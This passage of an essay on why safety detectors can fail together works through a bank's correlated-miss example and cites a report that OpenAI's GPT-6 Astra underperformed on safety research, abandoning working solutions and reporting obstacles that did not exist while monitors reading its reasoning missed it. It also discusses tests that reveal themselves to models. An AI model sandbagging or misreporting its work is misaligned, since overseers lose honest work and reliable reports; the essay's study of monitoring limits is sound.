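where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose the bank adds a language model that reviews every transcript and misses 15 of the 150 test violations, or 10%. If its misses had nothing to do with the readout's, the two would be expected to miss 0.8% of violations together, or 1.2 of the 150. In the bank's test, both miss the same four. That gives a correlation of about 0.23 and a joint miss rate of 2.7%, more than three times the rate under independence. Four or more shared misses would happen by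 chance only about 2% of the time. The second detector still helps a good deal, but multiplying the two miss rates would have exaggerated how much.

The bank could measure this correlation only because it had labelled violations. In a new domain without labels, neither the correlation nor the miss rates are known, so a claim that the detectors are independent needs an argument about how each source of evidence works. That argument is hard to make for detectors that process the same text. The Gemini readouts worked better alongside a language model, but the researchers measured this on labelled harmful requests.

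A recent failure at OpenAI shows how two sources of evidence can miss the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI's reviewer reads that same reasoning, so the absence of a flag added less evidence of compliance than it seemed to.

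A comparison of behaviour did provide evidence. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities work. This test didn't rely on the model's reasoning or on a monitor recognising misconduct. It doesn't show a motive, and one OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

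Tests can share a weakness too. Replaying real conversations with simulated tools may help check the results of artificial tests, but OpenAI says that flaws in the simulation can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, so both could be equally misleading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same family as the models they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay says that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but that this doesn't make Opus 4.8 unsafe.

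The cumulative view is sound only when the sources fail in different ways. In the bank's phone calls, the readout and the reviewing model can fail together because both depend on the speech-recognition transcript. If the software transcribes a customer's wrong answer to a security question as the right one, the transcript shows a valid identity check and both detectors are likely to pass the call. A customer's complaint, or a comparison of the original recordings with the bank's own records, could still reveal the disclosure because neither depends on the transcript.
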